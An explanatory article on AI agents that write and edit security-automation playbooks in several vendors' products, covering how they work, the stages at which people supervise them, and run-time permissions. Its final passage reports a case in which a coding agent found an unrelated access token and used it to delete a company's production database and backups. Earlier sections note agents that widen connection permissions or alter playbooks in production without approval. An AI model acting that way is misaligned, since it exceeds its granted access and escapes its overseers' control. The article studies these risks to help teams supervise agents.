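# AI agents that write security playbooks: how they work, how they fail and how to supervise them

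## What a security playbook is and what a builder agent adds

A security playbook is an automated workflow that starts when a security alert arrives and carries out a set sequence of checks and actions, such as looking up a user's account and then disabling it. Organisations use playbooks to respond to suspected attacks faster than their staff could by hand. Engineers used to write them step by step. Microsoft, Google and other vendors now offer builder agents, AI agents that write, edit or repair playbooks from a request in plain language. Playbooks act on real accounts and machines, so a mistake in one can lock employees out of their work or leave an attacker logged in.

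### How an alert reaches the security team

Computers, firewalls and applications record logins, connections and other events in logs. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches these logs for attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The paper describes a division of labour in which analysts examine alerts, engineers maintain the detection tools and automated responses, "red team" specialists look for blind spots, and a manager is responsible for the whole operation.

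Machines produce logs faster than anyone can read them, so the SOC relies on two kinds of software. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers the logs in one place and searches them for unusual activity. *IC-SECURE* (Kremer, Wudali and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The SIEM converts each log entry into a common set of named fields, such as source address or host name, and compares the entries with a library of detection rules. When entries match a rule, it raises an alert made up of those fields. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software then takes the alert and starts whichever playbook the team has assigned to it. Some products, such as Microsoft's Sentinel, do both jobs.

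Many alerts are wrong. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other national agencies, describes two ways a SIEM can fail. Rules that are too insensitive produce false negatives, where a real attack raises no alert. Too many logs and badly chosen filters produce false positives, where an alert has no attack behind it. Analysts who review enough false positives start to miss the real alerts. The agencies consider false positives the more common problem.

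A SOAR platform also has this problem, and the consequences can be more serious. An analyst who receives a false positive loses some time, but a playbook triggered by one may disconnect a working computer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of this risk and advises that SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team.

### The parts of a playbook

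OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 standard for writing and sharing playbooks, defines a playbook as a workflow of security actions that follow a logical process. An event, a schedule or a person can start it. Most playbooks in a SOC start in response to an alert.

A sample request from Microsoft shows the parts. ShiranShuster (2026), in *Introducing the next generation of SOC automation*, a post on Microsoft's own blog, suggested it to new users of the company's builder agent. It asks for a playbook that takes the user's name from the alert, checks whether the account exists in Entra ID (Microsoft's directory of user accounts) and, if it does, disables the account, opens a ticket and notifies the security team. In pseudocode:

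```
1  when an alert of the chosen type arrives:              # trigger
2      name = the user name in the alert                  # enrichment
3      account = look up name in the company directory    # enrichment
4      if account exists:                                 # condition
5          disable account                                # containment action
6          open a ticket                                  # action
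7          post a message to the security team            # action
```

The trigger in line 1 determines which alerts start the playbook. Microsoft's sample doesn't specify which ones ("based on the alert"), because in that product a separate rule ties a playbook to its alerts. A reader therefore can't tell from the playbook's code alone how often it will run.

Lines 2 and 3 are enrichment, which means they gather information without changing anything. If line 3 fails, the information is missing but no harm is done. Line 5 is a containment action, a step that restricts something in the network. OASIS's standard makes a similar distinction between investigation playbooks, which find out what an event has done, and mitigation playbooks, which limit the damage until a proper repair is possible. Teams normally reverse mitigation once the repair is complete. Microsoft's sample has no line that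 switches the account back on, so a person has to remember to do it.

The condition in line 4 is a weak safeguard because it checks only that the account exists, not that the alert is correct. Every current employee has an account, so a false positive that names a real user still proceeds to line 5.

The sample request omits error handling altogether. If the ticketing system is down when the run reaches line 6, the account is already off. Unless someone has planned for this case, the run may stop there, leaving an employee locked out and the security team unaware. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, technical documentation for playbooks in the OASIS format, describes the usual remedy. Each step can have one next step for success and another for failure, and the playbook as a whole can have an exception step. Even then, what counts as success depends on the tool that carries out the step.

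People who write requests for builder agents can easily forget to cover failure. Google's *Create and edit a playbook with Gemini* recommends that a request state an objective, a trigger, the actions and the conditions for those actions, but its list omits failure handling. *Automate Your SOC* (Bertram, 2026), an independent tutorial on Microsoft's tool, gives a better example, a request that tells the agent to record any error from the ticketing system on the incident and to retry no more than once.

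### Why teams want a builder agent

The seven lines of pseudocode leave out a good deal of work. Every line that touches another system needs a working connection to it, with credentials, the right field names and a way to handle errors. When the organisation replaces its ticketing system, someone has to rewrite the ticketing step (line 6 here) in every playbook that has one. Kremer and colleagues add that playbooks which respond to attacks need more frequent changes than those which only investigate, because the attacks change.

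Survey evidence also points to this labour as the main obstacle. In the SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), about 68% of respondents counted the engineering effort of deploying and maintaining automation among the hardest things about SOAR, compared with 48% for software costs. About 41% gave a lack of technical skills as a reason for not automating. Phishing response was the most commonly automated process, but only 52% of organisations had automated it.

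In *RSAC 2026*, a post on Microsoft's forum, the practitioner Marcel_Graewer (2026) writes that teams build a handful of playbooks for the obvious cases (isolate a machine, disable an account, post a message) and then stop, because the rest would take more work to build than they would save. Marcel_Graewer hopes that a fifteen-minute conversation with a builder agent will make those remaining workflows worthwhile, but was going by the documentation and asked people who had used the tool to report back.

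Microsoft is more confident. It claims that its agent usually goes from description to code in "a minute or two", compared with potentially hours of manual coding, and that most requests produce a workable playbook on the first attempt. It gives no measurements for either claim. Both claims are also about writing playbooks, while the respondents to the SANS survey complained about deployment and maintenance together, so it is unclear how much of that 68% a faster first draft would relieve. Nearly all of Marcel_Graewer's open questions are about what happens after a playbook is written: how to keep track of versions, how to change credentials without breaking a running playbook, and what the person on call will see when one fails at two in the morning.

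### Builder agent, playbook and AI step

Products with "AI" and "playbook" in their descriptions can contain AI in two quite different places, and the risks differ accordingly.

A builder agent does its work before any alert arrives. In Microsoft's version, the user describes the workflow, the agent asks questions and proposes a plan, and after approval it generates the code. The result is a playbook, which is an ordinary program. Whenever an alert arrives, the SOAR software executes the seven lines above in the same order, without using the language model. They run the same way whether a person or a model wrote them.

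An AI step is a playbook step where a model makes a fresh judgement on each run. Google's *Agentic Automation* gives an example in which an AI agent investigates an alert and returns a verdict, true positive or false positive, with a confidence score. The playbook then branches on the result. A true positive leads to steps such as isolating a machine or blocking a user, with no check on the confidence score. A false positive closes the alert if confidence is high and otherwise sends it to an analyst.

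In the account-disabling playbook, an AI step between lines 3 and 4 could decide whether the alert looks genuine. That would fill the gap in the condition, but the AI step's mistakes would be harder to find and fix than a mistake in a written line. If a builder agent writes line 3 so that it sometimes matches the wrong account, every run repeats the mistake, but a reviewer can find it by reading the line and fix it once. A reviewer can't check an AI step this way, because its next verdict depends on the next alert, and can only estimate from past verdicts how often it will be wrong.

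Practitioners seem wary of handing over that kind of judgement. Most people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but rejected them for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earlier ones concern much weaker models than today's. Still, many of the objections were that the models lacked information about the particular organisation, which a stronger model does not fix by itself.

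A builder agent can write a playbook that contains an AI step. Reviewing the code then checks what the builder agent wrote, but not what the AI step outputs when the playbook runs.

### Four points at which a person may or may not be in charge

Vendors' common claim that a human stays in control of these tools is not very informative unless they also say when. A stage in a playbook's life is unsupervised if it can take effect without a person agreeing to it first, and there are four stages to ask about.

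| Stage | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A person reads the plan and the code before accepting them | The agent's output enters the library unread |
| Activation | A named person switches the playbook on | The playbook goes live as soon as it exists |
| Each run | The playbook waits for a person before it restricts anything | The playbook acts at once |
| Later changes | A person compares the old and new versions and accepts the change | New versions take effect by themselves |

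Builder agents have changed the writing stage most. IC-SECURE, a 2023 system built by Kremer and colleagues, suggested a playbook's next step, and a security expert chose from a short list. Its first suggestion was correct more than 80% of the time in their tests. With a builder agent, the person approves a whole plan and then a whole program, which is supervision if they read both. Microsoft does not check the code automatically, as Bertram points out, so the writing is unsupervised if an engineer approves without reading.

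Activation is a separate decision. Microsoft's agent saves each new playbook as inactive, and an authorised user has to enable it. The company concludes that "no automated actions are taken without direct customer oversight", which is fair for activation but misleading for the runs that follow. An engineer can read all seven lines of the account-disabling playbook, find them correct and switch it on. Two of the four stages have then been properly supervised. If an alert that night names the finance director, who is logging in from a hotel abroad, the playbook finds that the account exists and disables it. The security team finds out from the message in line 7.

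Two of Microsoft's examples differ on this point. In one, the playbook isolates a machine and blocks an account before the SOC team receives any notice of the incident. In the other, which handles a potentially compromised user, the playbook opens the ticket and posts the message first, then emails two senior administrators Block and Ignore buttons and waits. It disables the account only if they choose Block. That wait is an approval gate, which in the seven lines would sit just before line 5, with lines 6 and 7 moved ahead of it.

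Speed is a good reason to leave the gate out. Attackers automate too, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists matching their speed as a benefit of automated response with SOAR, which an administrator who is asleep cannot do. But analysts seem to become less enthusiastic about automation once they use it. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), analysts ranked automation as the feature they most wanted before they tried the tools. Afterward, several worried about too much of it, and one asked for a "double check option" in case the automation made an error.

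A team might also do the opposite, accepting the agent's code unread and relying on a gate before line 5. An administrator must then press Block before any account is disabled, but sees only the name that the playbook supplies, and nobody has checked that line 3 looks up the right account.

Later changes are the easiest stage to overlook, because any review of the playbook has already happened. Google's builder agent can edit existing playbooks, and it shows the user the versions before and after the edit. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *Autonomous playbooks* describes playbooks that the company supplies and updates automatically, adding new ones to the customer's system as it releases them. A customer could therefore be running playbooks that differ from the ones it reviewed. The feature is on by default for customer environments created since 31 May 2026.

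A playbook's behaviour can also change after approval without anyone editing its code. Microsoft warns that its software may merge alerts from several sources into a single incident, giving an automation data its author did not expect. It also warns that incident titles may change when a customer moves to the newer Defender portal, and advises against rules that depend on them.

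## How a request becomes a running playbook

In Microsoft's Sentinel, the account-disabling request goes through a conversation, a plan, a code-writing stage and a test. After the user saves the result, someone still has to change two settings before it acts on live alerts. The builder agent is Cline, an AI coding agent that runs in a version of the Visual Studio Code editor inside Microsoft's Defender web portal. It uses a variant of OpenAI's GPT, according to Microsoft's application card for Sentinel, a public document on how the product's AI features work. Microsoft has not trained the model further on Sentinel or on any customer's data, so information about a particular organisation has to come from the settings, the alert or the person typing.

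### Connections to other systems

Before the first message, the customer creates an Integration Profile for each outside system the playbook will use. A profile holds the system's base address, authentication method and credentials. The example needs one for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change Entra ID, and one for ServiceNow, the ticketing system in Microsoft's sample request. The message to the security team may need a third profile.

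SOAR tools have usually relied on connectors, ready-made components that each offer a fixed list of actions. Microsoft's generator does without them. As ShiranShuster explains, the agent writes its own calls to the other system's API, the set of requests that the system accepts from programs. A team can therefore automate a tool for which nobody has built a connector, but it also loses the connector's fixed list. In Microsoft Graph, for instance, looking up an account and disabling it are two requests to the same address:

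```
GET    /users/{name}                               # line 3: look up the account
PATCH  /users/{name}   {"accountEnabled": false}   # line 5: disable the account
```

Changing the verb and adding one short field turns an enrichment request into a containment request. The containment request can succeed only if the profile's credentials permit it.

The customer can't change a profile's address or authentication method after creating it. If the customer's ServiceNow instance moves to a new address, someone has to create a new profile and point the existing playbooks at it. The generator therefore does not remove all the upkeep that SOAR users complain about.

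Sources disagree about licensing. uros-babic.cloud's *Generate playbooks using AI in Microsoft Sentinel* (2026), a practitioner's write-up from March, says customers need neither a separate licence for Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, nor the computing units that go with it. But ShiranShuster, who works at Microsoft, lists a Security Copilot workspace with European or US capacity as a prerequisite. According to Bertram, the units have to be available but the generator doesn't bill for them, which may explain the disagreement.

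### The request and the plan

The user names the playbook and the editor opens in Plan mode, where the agent discusses the workflow before writing it. ShiranShuster advises users to specify the data to extract, the actions to perform and any conditions. Bertram contrasts the weak request "Handle phishing alerts" with a strong one that specifies which alerts count, which fields to read, what to look up and what the ticket should contain. The strong request also rules out disabling the account automatically.

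The same approach would turn Microsoft's one-sentence sample into something like this:

> When a high-severity alert about a compromised account includes a user principal name, look up the account in Entra ID. If it exists and is not on the attached list of emergency accounts, open a ServiceNow ticket, post a message to the security channel, and then disable the account. If the lookup finds no account, or more than one, add a comment to the incident and stop. If ServiceNow returns an error, post the message anyway and include the error.

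A user principal name is a sign-in name formatted like an email address. Emergency accounts are administrator accounts that an organisation keeps for when normal sign-in fails. This version restricts the playbook to one kind of alert, protects the accounts that must stay active, sends the notifications before the containment action and covers two failures. With Microsoft's shorter sample, the agent has to ask about all of these details or guess them.

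In Plan mode, according to Bertram, users should expect clarifying questions, requests for permission to fetch API documentation, and a warning if an Integration Profile is missing. If the profile is missing, the user saves, leaves the editor, creates the profile and comes back. Microsoft's software adds its own instructions and context to the user's words before they reach the model.

The agent fetches documentation because ServiceNow, for example, may have changed its fields since the model's training ended. But API documentation doesn't include which account runs the payroll system overnight. The author has to supply that, and may not think of it unless the agent asks.

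At the end of the conversation, the agent proposes a plan, which the user can correct before the agent writes any code. The field from which the playbook takes a user's name deserves particular attention, because Microsoft has changed how Sentinel fills it in and asked customers in its release notes to update their queries and automation by 1 July 2026. Sentinel now uses the part of the user principal name before the "@" if available, then a plain name, then a display name. For john.doe@contoso.com, the playbook may receive only "john.doe".

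A company with two email domains can have two people with the same email prefix, and display names overlap even more easily. A plan that says only "look up the user from the alert" doesn't specify whose account the playbook will disable. A better plan names the field, describes how the playbook builds the full sign-in name from it, and has the playbook stop if the result is ambiguous.

Microsoft tested how the generator handles confusing or inappropriate requests and reports that it is more likely to return an error or ask for clarification than to write something overtly dangerous. That helps little with the account example, where the request is clear and legitimate, but the playbook could disable the wrong account or act on weak evidence.

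### The code and the test

Once the user approves the plan, the generator moves to Act mode and writes the playbook. It returns a Python program, documentation that explains the logic step by step, a flow diagram and a set of tests. The quality is "surprisingly good" for common scenarios, according to uros-babic.cloud, which still recommends a code review before production use.

Only the Python program runs. The documentation and the diagram help a reader navigate the code, but the same agent produced them, so a diagram that shows an approval gate does not prove that the code contains one. The user can keep changing the code through chat or in the editor. After a manual edit, the diagram may no longer match the code.

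The agent can then test the playbook on an alert that the SOC has already received. It asks the user for the alert's ID, summarises the changes the playbook would make, and waits for approval. A stored alert is a better test than an invented one because it has the fields, gaps and odd formats of the organisation's own data. If Sentinel supplies "john.doe" without the domain, the lookup in line 3 will probably fail during this test, before the playbook is used on live alerts.

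It is less clear whether the test takes real actions. Microsoft's application card describes a run on a sample alert, typically a sanitised one, that lets users see what actions the playbook "would take", which suggests a dry run. Bertram's tutorial treats the test as live. It recommends using a low-severity or laboratory alert and redirecting tickets and messages to a test queue or channel, which would be pointless if the run created none.

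It is safer to assume that an approved test carries out its actions. In the account example, approving the test would then disable the account named in the chosen alert. A team should pick an alert about an account it has created for testing. Keeping separate Integration Profiles for test and production systems, as Bertram advises, reduces the risk further.

### From saved code to live alerts

The saved playbook stays inactive until someone turns it on in the list of playbooks on the Automation page. After that, it still needs the automation rule that connects it to its alerts.

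The rule sets conditions on properties such as an alert's title, its severity and the product that raised it. It also lists the Sentinel workspaces (separate stores of log data) where it applies. When an alert meets the conditions, the rule runs the chosen playbook. Bertram recommends starting with a single product, severity level or test workspace.

Generated playbooks use a new kind of rule that Microsoft calls an enhanced alert trigger. It covers the whole tenant (one organisation's separate instance of Microsoft's cloud services) and accepts alerts from Sentinel, Defender and Microsoft's other detection products. A loosely written rule can therefore send the playbook alerts from products that the rule's author never considered.

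The rule can matter as much as the code. Suppose a reviewer approves the account-disabling playbook for alerts that report a confirmed stolen password. If a colleague later widens the rule to include sign-ins from unusual countries, the Python stays the same, but the playbook starts disabling travelling employees' accounts. Reviewers therefore need to see the rule next to the code.

Bertram notes that enhanced alert triggers also have no expiry date or priority order. A rule that a team creates during an attack stays in force until someone removes it. If one playbook gathers evidence about an account and another disables the account, the team can't use the rules to make the first run before the second, so it would have to put both jobs into one playbook.

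When an alert matches the rule, Microsoft's cloud runs the Python program. Microsoft says an ordinary sequence of actions typically takes less than a minute, depending on how quickly the other systems respond. However, *What’s New in Microsoft Sentinel and XDR* (klianos, 2026), a community member's summary of Microsoft's documentation, reports that automation rules may start up to ten minutes after an alert changes, once a customer has moved to the Defender portal. If that delay also applies to enhanced alert triggers, it would remove much of the speed that justifies omitting an approval gate. A team can measure the delay in a test by comparing the time of the alert with the time of the first action.

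### Documented limits

Microsoft sets the following limits in its how-to page for the generator, as Bertram summarised it on 22 June 2026:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Generated playbooks per tenant | 100 |
| Length of one playbook | 5,000 lines |
| Duration of one run | 10 minutes |
| Input | Alerts only |
| Integrations per tenant | 500 |
| Code | Python, without external libraries |

Three months earlier, klianos gave the same figures for the number of playbooks and the length of a run, also listed alerts as the only input, and mentioned a line limit without a number. The figure of 5,000 lines therefore comes only from Bertram. Microsoft's application card confirms that the generator writes only Python, but describes its triggers as "incident-driven". An incident can combine several alerts, so the data a playbook receives depends on whether an alert or an incident triggers it. Bertram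 and klianos agree on alerts, so that is the better assumption for someone writing a request.

The first two limits will rarely matter for a playbook like the example, whose logic fits in seven lines of pseudocode. The ten-minute limit is a bigger problem, because an approval gate has to wait for a person. If the playbook emails an administrator at two in the morning and waits for an answer within the same run, the run will end within ten minutes. A team that wants a longer wait could have the generated playbook only send the approval request and have something else disable the account after approval. The team could also build the gate in Azure Logic Apps, the visual workflow tool behind Sentinel's traditional playbooks.

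A slow outside system can also use up the ten minutes, leaving the account disabled and the security team unaware, as an unhandled ticketing error would.

The restriction to alerts makes mistakes harder to undo. A playbook that re-enables a wrongly disabled account would most naturally start when an analyst presses a button. According to Microsoft's card, generated playbooks don't directly cover manual or scheduled runs, for which it refers customers to Logic Apps. A team can therefore describe a playbook that disables accounts and have it in minutes, but may have to use Logic Apps to build the one that re-enables them.

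The limits that Bertram lists restrict the size and duration of each run, but not how often a playbook may run. A playbook that takes thirty seconds to disable one account can therefore run five hundred times, disabling five hundred accounts, without exceeding any of the limits.

### Preview or finished product

Microsoft introduced the generator as a preview, or trial release, on 23 February 2026, and also calls it a preview in its release notes for that month. *Generate playbooks using AI in Microsoft Sentinel is now generally available (GA)* (2026), a copy of a Microsoft release note from May, reports the end of the trial. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter of 4 September, includes the move to general availability in Sentinel's August news. Microsoft's application card describes the feature as a preview.

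The dates differ by a few months, but a customer in late 2026 can treat the generator as generally available, meaning Microsoft offers it for normal production use. The card's label is out of date, and its line about incident-driven triggers may be too. Anyone using the card in a risk assessment should check it against the current how-to page.

Microsoft is also moving Sentinel to the Defender portal, and after 31 March 2027 will support it only there. Customers still using the older Azure portal will have to move by then, or sooner if they want to use the generator, which already requires the Defender portal. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that playbooks were generally available in a new combined product, the Integrated Security Operations Center in Defender, with audit logs for automation still in preview.

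### Splunk's agent can run playbooks and repair connections

Splunk's Automation Builder Agent works on a visual canvas where each block is a step in the playbook and lines between blocks show the order. The user opens a new or existing playbook and chats with the agent beside it. According to Splunk's *Use the Automation Builder Agent to build and understand playbooks*, the agent places its suggestions on the canvas and the user accepts them in the chat. The agent can also edit a single block without rewriting the rest, for example to change a filter's condition or the field an action takes its data from.

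That suits small repairs, such as fixing the lookup in the account example. A user could ask the agent to read the full sign-in name in line 3, and would then have one block to check. In Microsoft's version, the same fix is an edit to a Python file, which is easy for a programmer to inspect but harder for an analyst who doesn't write code.

Users can also start from a past incident instead of a written description. Splunk suggests asking the agent to find an incident the user recently worked on and then automating the response to it. This gives the agent more detail than most people would think to type, but the playbook may also carry over details specific to that incident, such as the assumption that the affected user has only one account.

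The larger difference from Microsoft's generator is that Splunk's agent can also run a playbook when a user asks and, if the run fails, point out where and propose a fix. The account-disabling playbook does the same thing whoever starts it, so a request such as "run this and see whether it works" could lock someone out. Microsoft's generator asks for approval of a list of changes before its test. Splunk's page mentions no such list for runs and only gives general advice to keep a human involved and to review and test a playbook before activating it.

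The agent can also look for causes outside the playbook. Splunk's example is a problem with the permissions on an asset, a tool that the customer has connected to Splunk SOAR. The agent can suggest a repair and, if it has control over the asset, make the repair when the user asks. Suppose line 5 fails because the directory connection has permission to read accounts but not to disable them. The agent could widen the connection's permissions, which would make the playbook work but might also let other playbooks that use the connection disable accounts. A reviewer who compares the old and new versions of the playbook would find no difference, because the agent changed only the connection.

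According to Splunk's undated documentation, the agent requires version 10.1 or higher of Splunk's cloud platform and version 8.6.0 or higher of Splunk Enterprise Security. The agent isn't available on the systems that Splunk runs under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

### Google's assistant has narrower editing powers

In Google's Security Operations platform, the user creates an empty playbook, chooses its folder and the environment it applies to, and types a request to Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini returns a preview, and if it is wrong, the user rewrites the request. Google's instructions don't mention Gemini asking clarifying questions, so the quality of the first draft depends more on what the user remembers to include. *Accelerating SOAR* (Weidel and Ninichuck, 2026), a guide published in June by two Google employees, presents the assistant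 as a way to build playbooks without the specialised knowledge of visual editors and data formats that the task has traditionally required.

Google limits the assistant to integrations that the customer has already installed, but it can choose among them. If the author asks only to "enrich" a file hash (a short code that identifies a file), Gemini picks the installed integration that fits best. This is convenient for enrichment, but the choice matters for containment. An organisation may have several installed products that each block a user in a different way, so the author should name the one to use.

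The assistant can't use integration instances, which are the individually configured connections of an integration, such as one for a test directory and another for the production directory. It also can't build parallel actions or create reusable blocks of steps.

One of Google's sample requests sets a stricter condition. It is for a playbook that gathers more details about the account and checks the IP address with VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many malware scanners. The playbook disables the account only if the user is an administrator and the address is malicious. Unlike Microsoft's sample, this one requires evidence that something is wrong, but the accounts it disables are those whose loss would hurt an organisation most.

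When editing an existing playbook, Gemini can add, delete, move and replace steps and change the trigger, but it can't edit conditions. A condition often decides whether a containment action happens, but Gemini can bypass it without editing it. For example, if Gemini moves a step that disables accounts ahead of the condition, the playbook disables every account in the alerts. Widening the trigger also puts more accounts at risk. Google's before-and-after preview is therefore a better safeguard than the ban on editing conditions, provided the user reads it.

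Google's instructions end with the Create Playbook button and don't mention a separate activation step. A team that uses the assistant should check whether clicking the button makes the new playbook live.

### Changes in production at Torq and Palo Alto Networks

Torq, which also sells security automation, has an Agentic Builder that tests a workflow, deploys it when a person approves, and then adjusts it in production. If ServiceNow renames a field and the ticketing step starts to fail, an agent that repairs the step overnight does maintenance that builder agents otherwise leave to an engineer.

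If the product used the same ability on line 3 or 4 of the account example, it could change whose account the playbook disables, weeks after anyone last approved the playbook. Before buying such a product, a team should ask whether each adjustment waits for approval, and whether the team can limit unsupervised adjustments to steps that change nothing in the network.

Palo Alto Networks has an agent called Automation Engineer that builds playbooks. Despite the similar name, the company's autonomous playbooks are a separate product, which the company supplies and updates itself. Because it writes them for many customers, they are likely to have had more testing than a new playbook built from an analyst's description.

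The autonomous playbooks are limited to 100 runs an hour. Microsoft's published limits include nothing comparable. If a faulty detection rule produced thousands of false positives, the limit would slow the damage but not prevent it, since 800 runs could still happen in an eight-hour night.

The table compares the builder agents of the first four vendors with Palo Alto Networks' autonomous playbooks.

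| Product | Form of output | Who activates it | What the agent may execute itself | What can change after activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel playbook generator | Python code, documentation, flow diagram and tests | An authorised user switches it on, and a separate rule connects it to alerts | A test on an alert, after the user approves the changes | Users can edit the code by chat or by hand, and can widen the rule without touching the code |
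| Splunk Automation Builder Agent | Blocks on a visual canvas | A user marks the playbook as active | Playbooks that a user asks it to run, and repairs to outside items under its control | The agent can edit blocks, with the user accepting suggestions in chat, and can alter connections that the playbook uses |
| Google's Gemini assistant | A playbook of triggers, actions and conditions, shown first as a preview | A user creates it from the preview, with no separate activation step in the instructions | Google describes only writing and editing | Gemini can change the trigger and the steps but not the conditions, after a before-and-after preview |
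| Torq Agentic Builder | A workflow | A person approves deployment | Tests, and deployment after approval | The agent adjusts the workflow in production |
| Palo Alto Networks' autonomous playbooks | Playbooks that the vendor writes | On by default in environments created since 31 May 2026 | No builder agent takes part, and the playbooks can run up to 100 times an hour | The vendor updates them and adds new ones automatically |

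## What the author, the agent and the playbook are each allowed to do

The account-disabling playbook involves three sets of permissions. The author needs permission to use the generator and save the result. The builder agent needs some access while it writes and tests the playbook. The playbook acts under a run identity, the account and credentials it presents to other systems when it runs. When the playbook sends Entra ID a request to disable an account, Entra ID checks the run identity's permissions, not the author's.

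The run identity therefore usually determines how much harm a playbook can do. If its credentials can only read accounts, even a badly written playbook can't disable one. If they can disable every account in the company, only the playbook's code and trigger limit what it does.

### The author's roles in Sentinel

To use Microsoft's generator, an author needs two permissions in the Defender portal, which Bertram gives as "Detection tuning (manage)" and "Security Copilot (read)". Creating the rule that connects a playbook to alerts requires the Microsoft Sentinel Contributor role. Setting up credentials for Microsoft Graph requires access to Entra ID's application registrations. One person can hold all of this access, or a team can divide it.

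According to Microsoft's guide to Sentinel roles, a Contributor can manage incidents and edit detection rules and other Sentinel resources. These permissions don't include disabling a user, because authority over people's accounts comes from separate roles in Entra ID.

Microsoft's documents are slightly inconsistent about who can use the generator. The application card lists "Automation Contributor" as one of the roles that restrict access to qualified staff, but the role guide describes Microsoft Sentinel Automation Contributor as a role for Sentinel itself, not for user accounts. A team should use a trial account to check what each role allows before relying on it as a safeguard.

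Traditional Logic Apps playbooks have finer-grained roles. A Playbook Operator can run a playbook but not edit it, while a Logic App Contributor can do both. Automation rules run these playbooks through a Sentinel service account, which needs permission for the resource group (a container for related Azure resources) where the playbook is stored. According to Microsoft's instructions, only an Owner or User Access Administrator can grant this permission. Once the service account has it, any automation rule can run any playbook in the group. A team would therefore do better to store playbooks that disable accounts in a separate group from harmless enrichment playbooks.

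### Where the playbook gets its authority

A playbook made with the generator runs under the identity set by the credentials in the Integration Profiles. Microsoft supports six authentication methods, including API keys, passwords and OAuth2 client credentials. Bertram uses OAuth2 client credentials for Microsoft Graph.

An administrator first registers an application in Entra ID and creates a client secret, which works as the application's password. The administrator then chooses the application's Graph permissions, approves them for the whole organisation (Microsoft calls this admin consent), and copies the application's ID and secret into the profile. At run time, three things happen:

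1. The playbook sends the ID and secret to Microsoft's token service.
2. The service returns a temporary access token that carries the permissions the administrator approved.
3. The playbook attaches the token to each request, and Graph accepts or refuses the request according to those permissions.

Bertram's profile requests the scope `https://graph.microsoft.com/.default`, which covers every Graph permission already approved for the application. If the application has permission to disable accounts, even a playbook that only looks them up receives a token that can disable them. To narrow the token, someone has to reduce the application's permissions in Entra ID.

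These are application permissions, which work with no user signed in. The alternative, delegated permissions, lets a program act for a signed-in user and do only what that user may do. A playbook that responds to alerts automatically has no signed-in user, so it needs application permissions, which generally cover the whole directory. In a company with 5,000 employees, the playbook's credentials can disable all 5,000 accounts, regardless of who wrote the playbook.

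The tenant-wide alert trigger is just as broad. Limiting the rule to one Sentinel workspace reduces the number of alerts that start the playbook, but it doesn't limit which accounts the playbook can disable. An alert in the finance workspace might name an engineer, and the credentials the playbook uses work on that engineer's account too.

Storing credentials for so many systems in one place also creates a maintenance problem. Marcel_Graewer asked how to replace credentials safely and whether Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets, protects the profiles. Microsoft's general advice to customers, in its guidance on Sentinel's ready-made integrations, is to keep secrets in approved locations and out of playbook code, replace them on a schedule, and use named service accounts so that the team can trace automated actions. For Graph, at least, replacement need not cause an outage, because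 Entra ID accepts more than one secret for the same application. An engineer can add a new secret, put it in the profile, run a test, and then delete the old one.

### How an analyst can borrow the playbook's authority

Suppose a junior analyst may write playbooks but has no role that allows disabling accounts. If the analyst opens Entra ID and tries to disable the finance director's account, Entra ID refuses. The analyst can get the same result through a playbook:

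1. The analyst asks the builder agent for a playbook that disables whichever account an alert names, using the team's existing Graph profile.
2. A user with the necessary permissions activates the playbook and connects it to a type of alert. In a small team, this may be the same analyst.
3. An alert names the finance director.
4. The playbook presents the profile's credentials, and Graph disables the account.

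Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with certain authority, and the problem arises when someone who lacks that authority can get the program to use it for them. The analyst can cause this without intending any harm, for example by automating a job that a senior colleague used to do by hand.

Microsoft's application card relies mainly on access control and on people reading the code to address deliberate misuse, such as a playbook written to steal data or cause disruption. Only users with certain roles can use the generator, and they are "typically trusted, trained personnel". They can see the code before activation, so a review would probably catch malicious intent. But those users include the person who requested the playbook, so review protects against a malicious author only if someone else reads the code. Microsoft also recommends that customers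 put each generated playbook through peer review and formal approval, as they would a colleague's script, which is a stronger safeguard than making the code visible.

Borrowed authority is also one reason to have playbooks. A SOC may want its night analysts to stop an attack without making each of them a directory administrator. A fixed, reviewed playbook that disables one account under stated conditions gives them much less power than an administrator role would. The Logic Apps roles support this by letting an operator run a playbook without being able to change it. The arrangement fails when the people who borrow the authority can also change the conditions. In Sentinel, anyone who can widen the rule can do this, even without editing the code.

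In Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XSIAM security platform, a user's role can also stop a playbook task, even when the stored credential would have been sufficient. According to the platform's documentation, *Playbooks*, users need at least View permission for credentials to select a stored secret in a playbook task. If a user's role has this permission set to None, any task that has to fetch a credential fails during execution, because the system can't retrieve the secret "under your role's restricted context".

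In the example, setting the junior analyst's credentials permission to None would keep the analyst from using the directory connection. But the check only covers whether the analyst may use stored credentials, so an analyst with View permission passes it even without the right to disable accounts. How the check applies is also less clear when an alert starts the playbook instead of a person, and a customer should ask Palo Alto Networks whose role applies then.

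### What the builder agent can reach

Microsoft gives its builder agent fairly little access of its own, since a person has to approve each test and activate the result. A test presumably uses the same Integration Profiles as the finished playbook, so an approved test has all the run identity's permissions. Splunk's agent can have more access, since it can repair the connections it controls.

General coding agents are a harder case, because they often work on an engineer's computer or in a company's code, where they may come across credentials that nobody meant to give them. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published the most direct account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

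The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a deletion request, which Railway's API carried out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups stored with it.

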